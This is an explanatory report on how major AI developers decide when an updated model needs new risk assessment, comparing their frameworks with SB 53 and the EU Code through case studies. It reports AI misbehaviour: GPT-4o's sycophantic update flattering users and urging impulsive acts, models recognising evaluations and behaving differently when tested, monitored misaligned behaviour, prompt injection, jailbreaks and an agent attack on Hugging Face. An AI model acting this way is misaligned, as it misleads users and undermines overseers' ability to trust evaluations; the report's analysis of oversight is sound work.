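It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to allow for progress before the next full assessment. These serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but the gap has no fixed size. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards.

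*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall, but one of its main criticisms is that Google DeepMind relies on its own judgement. The first part of the test at least involves something the company can measure, but the second depends on what the company believes about its own justification, which outsiders would have difficulty checking.

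### New features, fine-tuning access and released weights

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that explains how the company's protections reduce a severe risk. Each category of risk has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".

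Because of this design, a large improvement does not always trigger the rule. If OpenAI has already treated a model as High for cybersecurity and written a Safeguards Report for it, an update that makes the model much better at hacking may require nothing new, as long as the updated model has no plausible chance of reaching Critical. The old safeguards may well be adequate, but that depends on how wide the range between High and Critical is.

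OpenAI lists four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system, including significant ones used only internally, that substantially advances the capability frontier
- a "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model that makes its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

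OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features as changes in deployment conditions. None of these requires OpenAI to train the model further. For fine-tuning, the trigger is opening the service, not each customer's fine-tuning job. Releasing the weights also affects how OpenAI tests a model. OpenAI says its evaluations should reflect the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if its weights will be public.

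The browser in the June update is a significant new feature on any ordinary reading, but OpenAI would have to decide whether the March reports still applied. Its policy is to test models at their highest settings, with the best scaffolding available and very few safety refusals. If it had tested the March model with a browser and a large thinking budget, it could reasonably keep some of the results.

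The example of incremental updates is harder to apply because it covers only updates that unexpectedly increase capabilities, and OpenAI may need to test an update to find out whether it has done so. Under the framework, if a model did not reach High, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from it will also ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capabilities have increased significantly. This presumption works well for a model far below the High threshold, but a modest fine-tuning run could be enough to move a model from just below the threshold to above it.

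When OpenAI published the framework, it wrote that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and that more frequent releases therefore required tests that scale. It runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model and sets scores in advance that indicate when the model may have reached a threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The automated tests could also help decide whether an update is covered, although the framework places them after that decision.

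OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether a model is covered when this is unclear. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that companies' frameworks, including those of all three developers, sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### How OpenAI restates the EU Code

OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its work on severe risks and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an application of parts of it to specific laws. The two have different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, in line with SB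 53. An update that made an attack with 200 deaths more likely could therefore matter under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's rule for updating a Model Report repeats the EU Code's main test, whether the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". But OpenAI's wording is weaker than the Code's in several places:

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
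|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluations | The developer must run them at trigger points it defines | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Trigger points | The developer must describe and justify them | They "may include" the release of an updated model or a possible material change in its risk profile |
| Examples of changes to the model | Further post-training, more tools, more inference compute | Further post-training |
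| Changes in use or integration | Material changes in how people use the model or build it into systems | Use, or integration into OpenAI's own systems, that materially increases risk |
| Exception to the six-monthly update | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |

The last difference could affect many updates. If OpenAI gave a model several new tools and its propensities shifted, but its capabilities stayed about the same, OpenAI's own policy would let the company skip the six-monthly update. The Code would require that update unless another exception applied.

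The looser wording may not matter much, because OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, and the full framework that a signatory gives the AI Office may be stricter. OpenAI's paraphrase also doesn't change what the Code requires. Still, someone who read only the public document would misunderstand when an update is due.

OpenAI commented on its approach again in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It described how it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework". It said its two frameworks together help turn principles into practical decisions about risk assessment, safeguards, model reporting and continuing updates, and that it would keep strengthening its compliance. It also argued that the rules must stay flexible as the technology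 advances.

OpenAI's statement contains no trigger for reassessing a changed model. Its main practical example is a programme that gives vetted defenders, including European agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, access to OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity models. A written trigger would be useful for changes like extending this access to more people, but OpenAI explains only the programme's purpose, which is to help defenders while reducing misuse.

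### Who has defined "substantially modified"?

The three companies have responded differently to SB 53's requirement that they explain how they apply the term.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a definition with its two-part test. Its framework does not mention SB 53 alongside the test, but "substantial modification" is nearly the statute's phrase, and the reference to undermining the justification resembles the EU Code. Google DeepMind therefore appears to use one test for both California and the EU. The test covers only increases in capability, so training away a model's refusals might not count, even though most people would call that a substantial modification if it made the model dangerous. The framework also ties the test to a further assessment, not to a public report, and its disclosure section is mainly about sharing information with governments. Any duty to publish a report on the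 modified model would come from SB 53 itself.

**OpenAI** neither uses nor defines the term in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53. It limits the document's update rule to models subject to the EU AI Act, even though it treats the EU Model Report and the Californian transparency report as the same kind of document. For a model sold in both places, updating the EU report would still not give Californians a public report, because the EU report is confidential. Omitting the term is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a developer describe how it makes this decision.

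OpenAI describes when it publishes results in three other places, but an update that keeps the model's name could fall outside all of them. The Preparedness Framework promises information "for major deployments", the Frontier Governance Framework mentions system cards or other reporting "when a model launches", and the July statement refers to system cards with "major releases".

**Anthropic** separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to the company's compliance documents. Its Californian test therefore belongs in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it also uses for other regulatory requirements. The voluntary and legal triggers can differ, so a model might need a new transparency report in California without needing a separate analysis under the voluntary policy,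 or the reverse. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it also proposed a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". The announcement did not define the phrase, so a federal law with that wording would leave the trigger unclear, as SB 53 does.

### Do tools and scaffolding count?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest of the voluntary policies on this point. Significant new features or an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier can trigger an assessment. If OpenAI built the team of copies described earlier, it might have to assess the whole system. If an outside firm built it, only OpenAI's general promise to watch for better scaffolding and reassess its evaluations as needed would apply.

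Google DeepMind includes scaffolding and inference compute in its tests but not in its trigger. In a full assessment, it tries to apply the scaffolding, computing power and other aids that people are likely to use with the model. After post-training runs, it checks whether a new assessment is needed, but adding a browser to an unchanged model involves no such run. The browser might count as a "meaningful new capability" if the company treated the result as a new version, but the framework leaves this unclear. For models that have already reached one of its capability levels, the company considers the scope of a deployment when judging the remaining risk.

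The trigger in Anthropic's voluntary policy depends on whether a "model" is significantly more capable. It doesn't mention tools or scaffolding, though the company could consider a new tool when judging capability. The regular Risk Report would still have to cover the model later.

None of the three policies lists a larger thinking budget as a reason to reassess a model, although the EU Code does. A company that followed these policies exactly might consider the larger budget in the June update only because the update also included further training and a browser.

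The three companies' rules, together with the one that Anthropic abandoned, compare as follows:

| Company | Trigger | What it measures | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (former rule) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Compute growth; elapsed time | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, 15 October 2024; replaced 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Elapsed time | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
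| Anthropic | Separate analysis if a public model is "significantly more capable" than all those analysed, or an internal one poses significantly greater risks | Case-by-case judgement | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | New assessment if a material gain in capability could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Quick capability tests, then judgement | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
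| OpenAI | New assessment if a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Case-by-case judgement | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | New assessment if new features, fine-tuning access or released weights make earlier reports inapplicable | Change in deployment conditions | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | New EU Model Report if the basis for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" | Case-by-case judgement, with optional quick tests | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
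| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update the EU Model Report of its most capable models | Elapsed time, unless an exception applies | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |

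## What have developers done after changing released models, and who checked?

Developers have usually retested their major upgrades and published a system card at release. They have been less consistent about updates that keep a model's name, models they consider less advanced, and settings that let a model compute for longer. Their 2026 system cards often combine new tests with conclusions about an earlier model. Outside testers have contributed to some of these assessments, but the developers decide which changes to assess. No regulator appears to have overruled such a decision.

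### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

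The update was routine for OpenAI, which had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, each with new post-training. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal for reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

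The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations were mostly about harm caused by malicious users, and none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

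The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it could do only because it still controlled the weights. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. Its release notes contained little information, and it reserved system cards for big launches. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticised the company's first explanation as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

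Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain versions early, and explain the known limitations of incremental updates.

The update changed GPT-4o's propensities, which is strong evidence against requiring a new risk assessment only when capabilities increase, as Google DeepMind's framework does. It also supports testing changes together, since none of them had looked harmful alone.

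### New tools in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI handled a larger change more formally in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. The product combined Operator, which used websites by clicking and typing, with deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports. It could also run code and read information from services the user had connected, such as email.

OpenAI published a separate system card on launch day, 17 July. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, a first for any of its releases, and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm and was acting as a precaution. It also tested the agent's resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent. This risk matters much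 more once a model can open web pages and act on their contents.

OpenAI had also trained the model behind the agent to use these tools, so the new assessment does not show how the company would have treated a browser added to an unchanged model. But OpenAI assessed what the whole product could do, which is the right approach for an update like the hypothetical one in June. Testing the model without its tools would have revealed little about prompt injection.

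### One release without a report and one with a late report

Three months before the agent's release, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards were the industry's main way of telling the public about its safety testing. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it published some safety results on a new web page. It argued that the model added no new ways for users to interact with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

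That comparison was reasonable for risks that depend on general ability, but it could not rule out a change in how the model tends to behave. Soon after the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most intelligent model, but published a model card only about three weeks later. Before then, Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Critics found the card sparse. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety reporting promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

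Neither company's reason would clearly work in California today. SB 53 makes no exception for a new frontier model that is weaker than the developer's best, or for an experimental release to the general public. (It is uncertain whether the law would have covered these two models, because neither company disclosed its training compute.)

### What Anthropic tested again for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

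Anthropic published system cards for three successive versions of its most capable model in 2026: version 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September (84 days later) and 5.2 on 9 November (69 days later). Each version comes in two configurations with the same weights. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users.

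Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and relies on both new tests and earlier conclusions. In each system card, Anthropic explains how the new model changes the assessment in its latest Risk Report. For version 5.1, that report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July.

| Risk | New evidence for version 5.1 | What Anthropic carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Expert red-teaming and virology tests | The cautious assumption that the model can help, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk low |
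| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Tests of designing and analysing biological sequences; an exercise with biologists | The expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5 |
| Automated AI research | Internal measures; testing by METR | Its reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold |
| Misaligned behaviour | Automated audits; monitoring of the model's use inside the company | The argument in the Risk Report, with updates |

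Anthropic therefore repeated much of the testing but reused a good deal of the reasoning. This is sensible for the first row. If a company already assumes its model is dangerous and has matching safeguards in place, another test confirming the danger adds little. Checking whether the safeguards still work on the new version matters more.

Anthropic ran red-teaming and several automated tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of the model, which had not been trained to refuse requests, rather than on the version it released. It did so because the released version refused some of the biology tasks, which would have made it look less capable than it was. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot as representative, but readers can't confirm that from the published results. In the summary of its findings, the company also states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot,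 which is hard to reconcile with the details a few pages later.

The virology results show how much a comparison can depend on the test. Anthropic had just updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, so that newer models could use their thinking settings.

| Model | Score with the old software | Score with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
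| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Changing the software reversed the order of the two older models and moved their scores by 0.03 or 0.04, several times the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had kept the old score for Mythos 5 and run only the new model on the new software, it would have seen a small improvement (from 0.56 to 0.58) instead of a slight fall. It avoided this mistake by retesting the older models. A developer that relies on an old benchmark score to show that an update is "similarly safe" should also retest the older model.

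The test has also lost most of its value as a warning, because Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches the human expert average of 0.221, and all three models score more than twice that. Human judgement therefore carried more weight. Biology experts who had worked with both versions rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5. Of three chemistry experts, two found it equivalent to Mythos 5 and one gave it the lowest possible score. With so few reviewers, a small increase in risk could easily go unnoticed.

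In an automated test of how well models can run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the models' scores were close to the maximum and the test used simulated people. Those are real weaknesses, but they are also reasons to run a better test. Under the EU Code, this kind of uncertainty should count against the developer.

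The update changed safeguards as well as weights. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, even though it is stronger at hacking than any model Anthropic had previously released to the public. Anthropic described the change, tested how well the remaining filters resisted attack, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of critical severity. It also disclosed that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although its chat service's system prompt reduced the problem. An assessment of dangerous capabilities alone would include neither finding.

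### Conclusions based on another model

Developers often assess a less advanced model by reasoning from a stronger one they have already assessed. Anthropic had rated the risk of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5 as very low. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating because it judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall and found no new worrying properties in it.

This argument is similar to the EU Code's rule on similarly safe models and has the same weakness, because the conclusion is only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recently disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests made it less certain of its earlier judgement. Opus 5's original rating therefore became doubtful without any change to the model.

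A model can also become riskier while remaining behind the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, puts the risk from misalignment at very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic could report this increase because it had tested the upgrade, even though the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Under its general approach, Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies for such models, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, arguing that the results would be unlikely to change its conclusions. Skipping these studies saves scarce experts' time, but it depends on the company first showing with less laborious tests that the model is behind the frontier.

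OpenAI has often documented upgrades as additions to an earlier system card. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described its safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers must consult two older documents to learn what those measures are, and some may differ for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI has also reused results for a "Pro" version of a model, which uses more inference compute for each answer. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. According to the website 4o4-ai, which quotes the card, OpenAI generally relied on the results for GPT-5.5 when assessing GPT-5.5 Pro. It tested the Pro setting separately only "in certain cases" where the extra compute could materially affect the risks or the choice of safeguards.

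That is close to the EU Code's approach to a larger thinking budget, and it is reasonable if the ordinary tests already show a wide safety margin. However, the company must predict the extra compute's effect before deciding whether to measure it. For a model just below a dangerous level of hacking ability, a short test at the Pro setting would be much more convincing than a prediction.

### Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and a disputed threshold

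Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November release as an upgrade with better programming, reasoning and vision. The new version generates text up to 30% faster than version 5.1, and an optional mode makes it up to 2.5 times faster again.

Anthropic again had biologists use the model to plan research, but gave them different tasks. For Mythos 5.1, teams designed ways to make crops resistant to an engineered fungus, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. For Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants gave that answer for a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 14 of 16 did for a task on rare earths. The shares are similar, but because the tasks differed, we can't tell from them whether the upgrade made the model more useful. Graders also estimated that people would need 15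 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the Claude Opus 5.5 work. These estimates are a better measure of change if both models were given the same tasks.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but objected that the company had not made clear what result would have reached it. In his view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each upgrade and then decides by intuition, mostly with good results. He was less confident that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Without a number fixed beforehand, each modest improvement can look too small to matter.

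His main disagreement was about automated AI research. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because it had not seen AI double the pace of its own progress over a sustained period, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. A few days before Anthropic released version 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic again concluded that its model was below the threshold.

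METR's central estimate is just under 2, so it does not contradict Anthropic's first reason, and it has no direct bearing on the second. But METR's upper estimate is 3, so readers cannot be confident that the true figure is below 2. A developer that promised to leave a safety margin would struggle to justify a decision this close to the threshold. The dispute also shows the value of outside access, since without METR's estimate critics would have had only the company's own figures.

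Another critic, cheema (2026), questioned on the forum LessWrong whether the behavioural tests still measure what they used to. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In Anthropic's audits, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, indicated that this recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema credited Anthropic with measuring this, but objected that the company gave almost no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

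Comparing versions is particularly difficult if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. A newer version that detects these signs more often could score the same as its predecessor on the same test while behaving worse in ordinary use.

### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a new version changing a company's conclusion about risk. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened web browser, combined them to escape the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

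OpenAI slowed development while it strengthened its protections. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, to make its research environments more secure. It published the system card on 3 September. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use of Astra in which the model uses tools, which takes a significant amount of computing power.

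OpenAI compared Astra's propensities with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by running a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The monitor flagged Astra for more serious misaligned behaviour about half as many times as Sol. This is a good way to examine an upgrade because so many realistic tasks can reveal fairly rare behaviour. But outsiders cannot repeat the test because the tasks are internal, and the result depends on how well the monitor recognises misbehaviour in each model.

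OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. According to the change log, the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Anthropic had similarly corrected its *System Card* (2026) for version 5 two days after publishing it. The changelog shows that most of the corrections were minor, such as fixing wrong labels on charts, but the company also revised its account of one set of safeguards.

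### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerned safeguards, not whether a model had been "substantially modified". In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI read the requirement more narrowly and said it was confident it had complied.

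OpenAI had published a system card for the model, so the dispute was about whether it had followed its framework, not whether it owed the public a report. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to write a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it, and lets the company change the plan when needed.

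The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

A complaint about an unreported modification would be harder to bring. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published rating of the model with the company's published promises. Someone who suspected that an update was substantial would need evidence of how much the model had changed and a standard for judging whether the change was substantial. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 does not contain such a standard.

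### Who can contest a developer's judgement?

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Office can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can require access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

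As Stan points out, a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The same fine applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum of 3% would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

The first requests, on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, thought they were less simple than the title suggested. In his experience, the AI Office had been very cooperative before August, but now expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied in another way.

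The Commission's later questions were more relevant to reassessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions test whether the companies responded properly to incidents, but they do not show that the Commission has challenged a decision that an update was too small to assess.

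According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically need more detail from them, including about changes made throughout a model's life. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code. These providers avoid the Code's specific rules on reassessment, but may have to justify how they handle each update individually.

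A company that builds on someone else's model can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint that the provider has broken the rules, and the Commission's scientific panel can alert the office to a systemic risk. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these companies, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

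Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, so a competitor or advocacy group has to persuade that office to act. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These employees may be the most important source of information about an unreported change, because they can see internal test results that are never published.

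| Who | Information available to them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Model Reports, plus records and model access on request | Question the provider, test the model, and have it restricted or the provider fined |
| Company building on a model | The provider's documentation and its own tests | Complain to the AI Office |
| California's Attorney General | Public reports and whatever an investigation uncovers | Sue for a civil penalty |
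| Developer's employees | Internal tests and decisions, depending on their role | Report to the authorities, with some legal protection |
| Researchers and advocacy groups | System cards, public frameworks and the product itself | Publish their findings, or complain |

California's law also gives no state body a right to test a model, so the Attorney General would have to prove most cases from documents and witnesses. The EU has the right to test but depends heavily on what providers tell it. The Future Society and other organisations argued in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results, and to follow its first requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

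### What an outsider can verify

Outsiders can check dates and documents fairly easily. They can see whether a system card appeared on the day of release, and compare it with the previous card to find tests that have been dropped. Anthropic announced one such change in advance. In the card for version 5.1, it said it intended to drop a test of whether a model can evade DNA order screening, because it doubted that the results reflected real danger. Without that notice, readers would have had to spot the omission in the next card themselves. Outsiders can also compare a system card with the developer's published framework, as the Midas Project did.

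Outsiders can also test the product. A researcher who runs the same questions through an API every week may notice that a model has changed even if the company hasn't announced an update. But the researcher often can't tell whether the cause was further training, a new system prompt or a different filter, and the difference can matter under the rules. Filters also limit how much outsiders can learn about dangerous abilities. A member of the public who tests Fable 5.1 on biology will mostly measure its safeguards, while Anthropic's experts tested a version without them.

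Some facts that determine a developer's legal duties are not public. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic calls it a new model and describes its training in general terms, but does not disclose whether it comes from the same pre-training run as version 5. Under the EU rules, that fact determines whether the developer must do a full assessment before release in every case or only if the change is material. Anthropic tested the model extensively anyway, so the answer mattered little here. If a company had tested less, outsiders would not know which rule to apply.

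The EU's most detailed document, the Model Report, is confidential, so the public cannot see which conditions would invalidate the developer's case for accepting the risks, or tell whether a later update met one of them. A published summary might mention the main risks and safeguards but omit those conditions. METR and other outside evaluators can see more, but they generally depend on the developer for access and can examine only the versions they receive.

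Decisions not to reassess are the hardest to check. When a developer tests an upgrade and reports the results, critics can dispute its reasoning, as Mowshowitz did. But a developer that decides a change is immaterial may publish nothing, and the only record may be an internal note that the AI Office can request. The office would first need a reason to ask for it, such as an incident, a complaint or an unexplained change in the model's behaviour.
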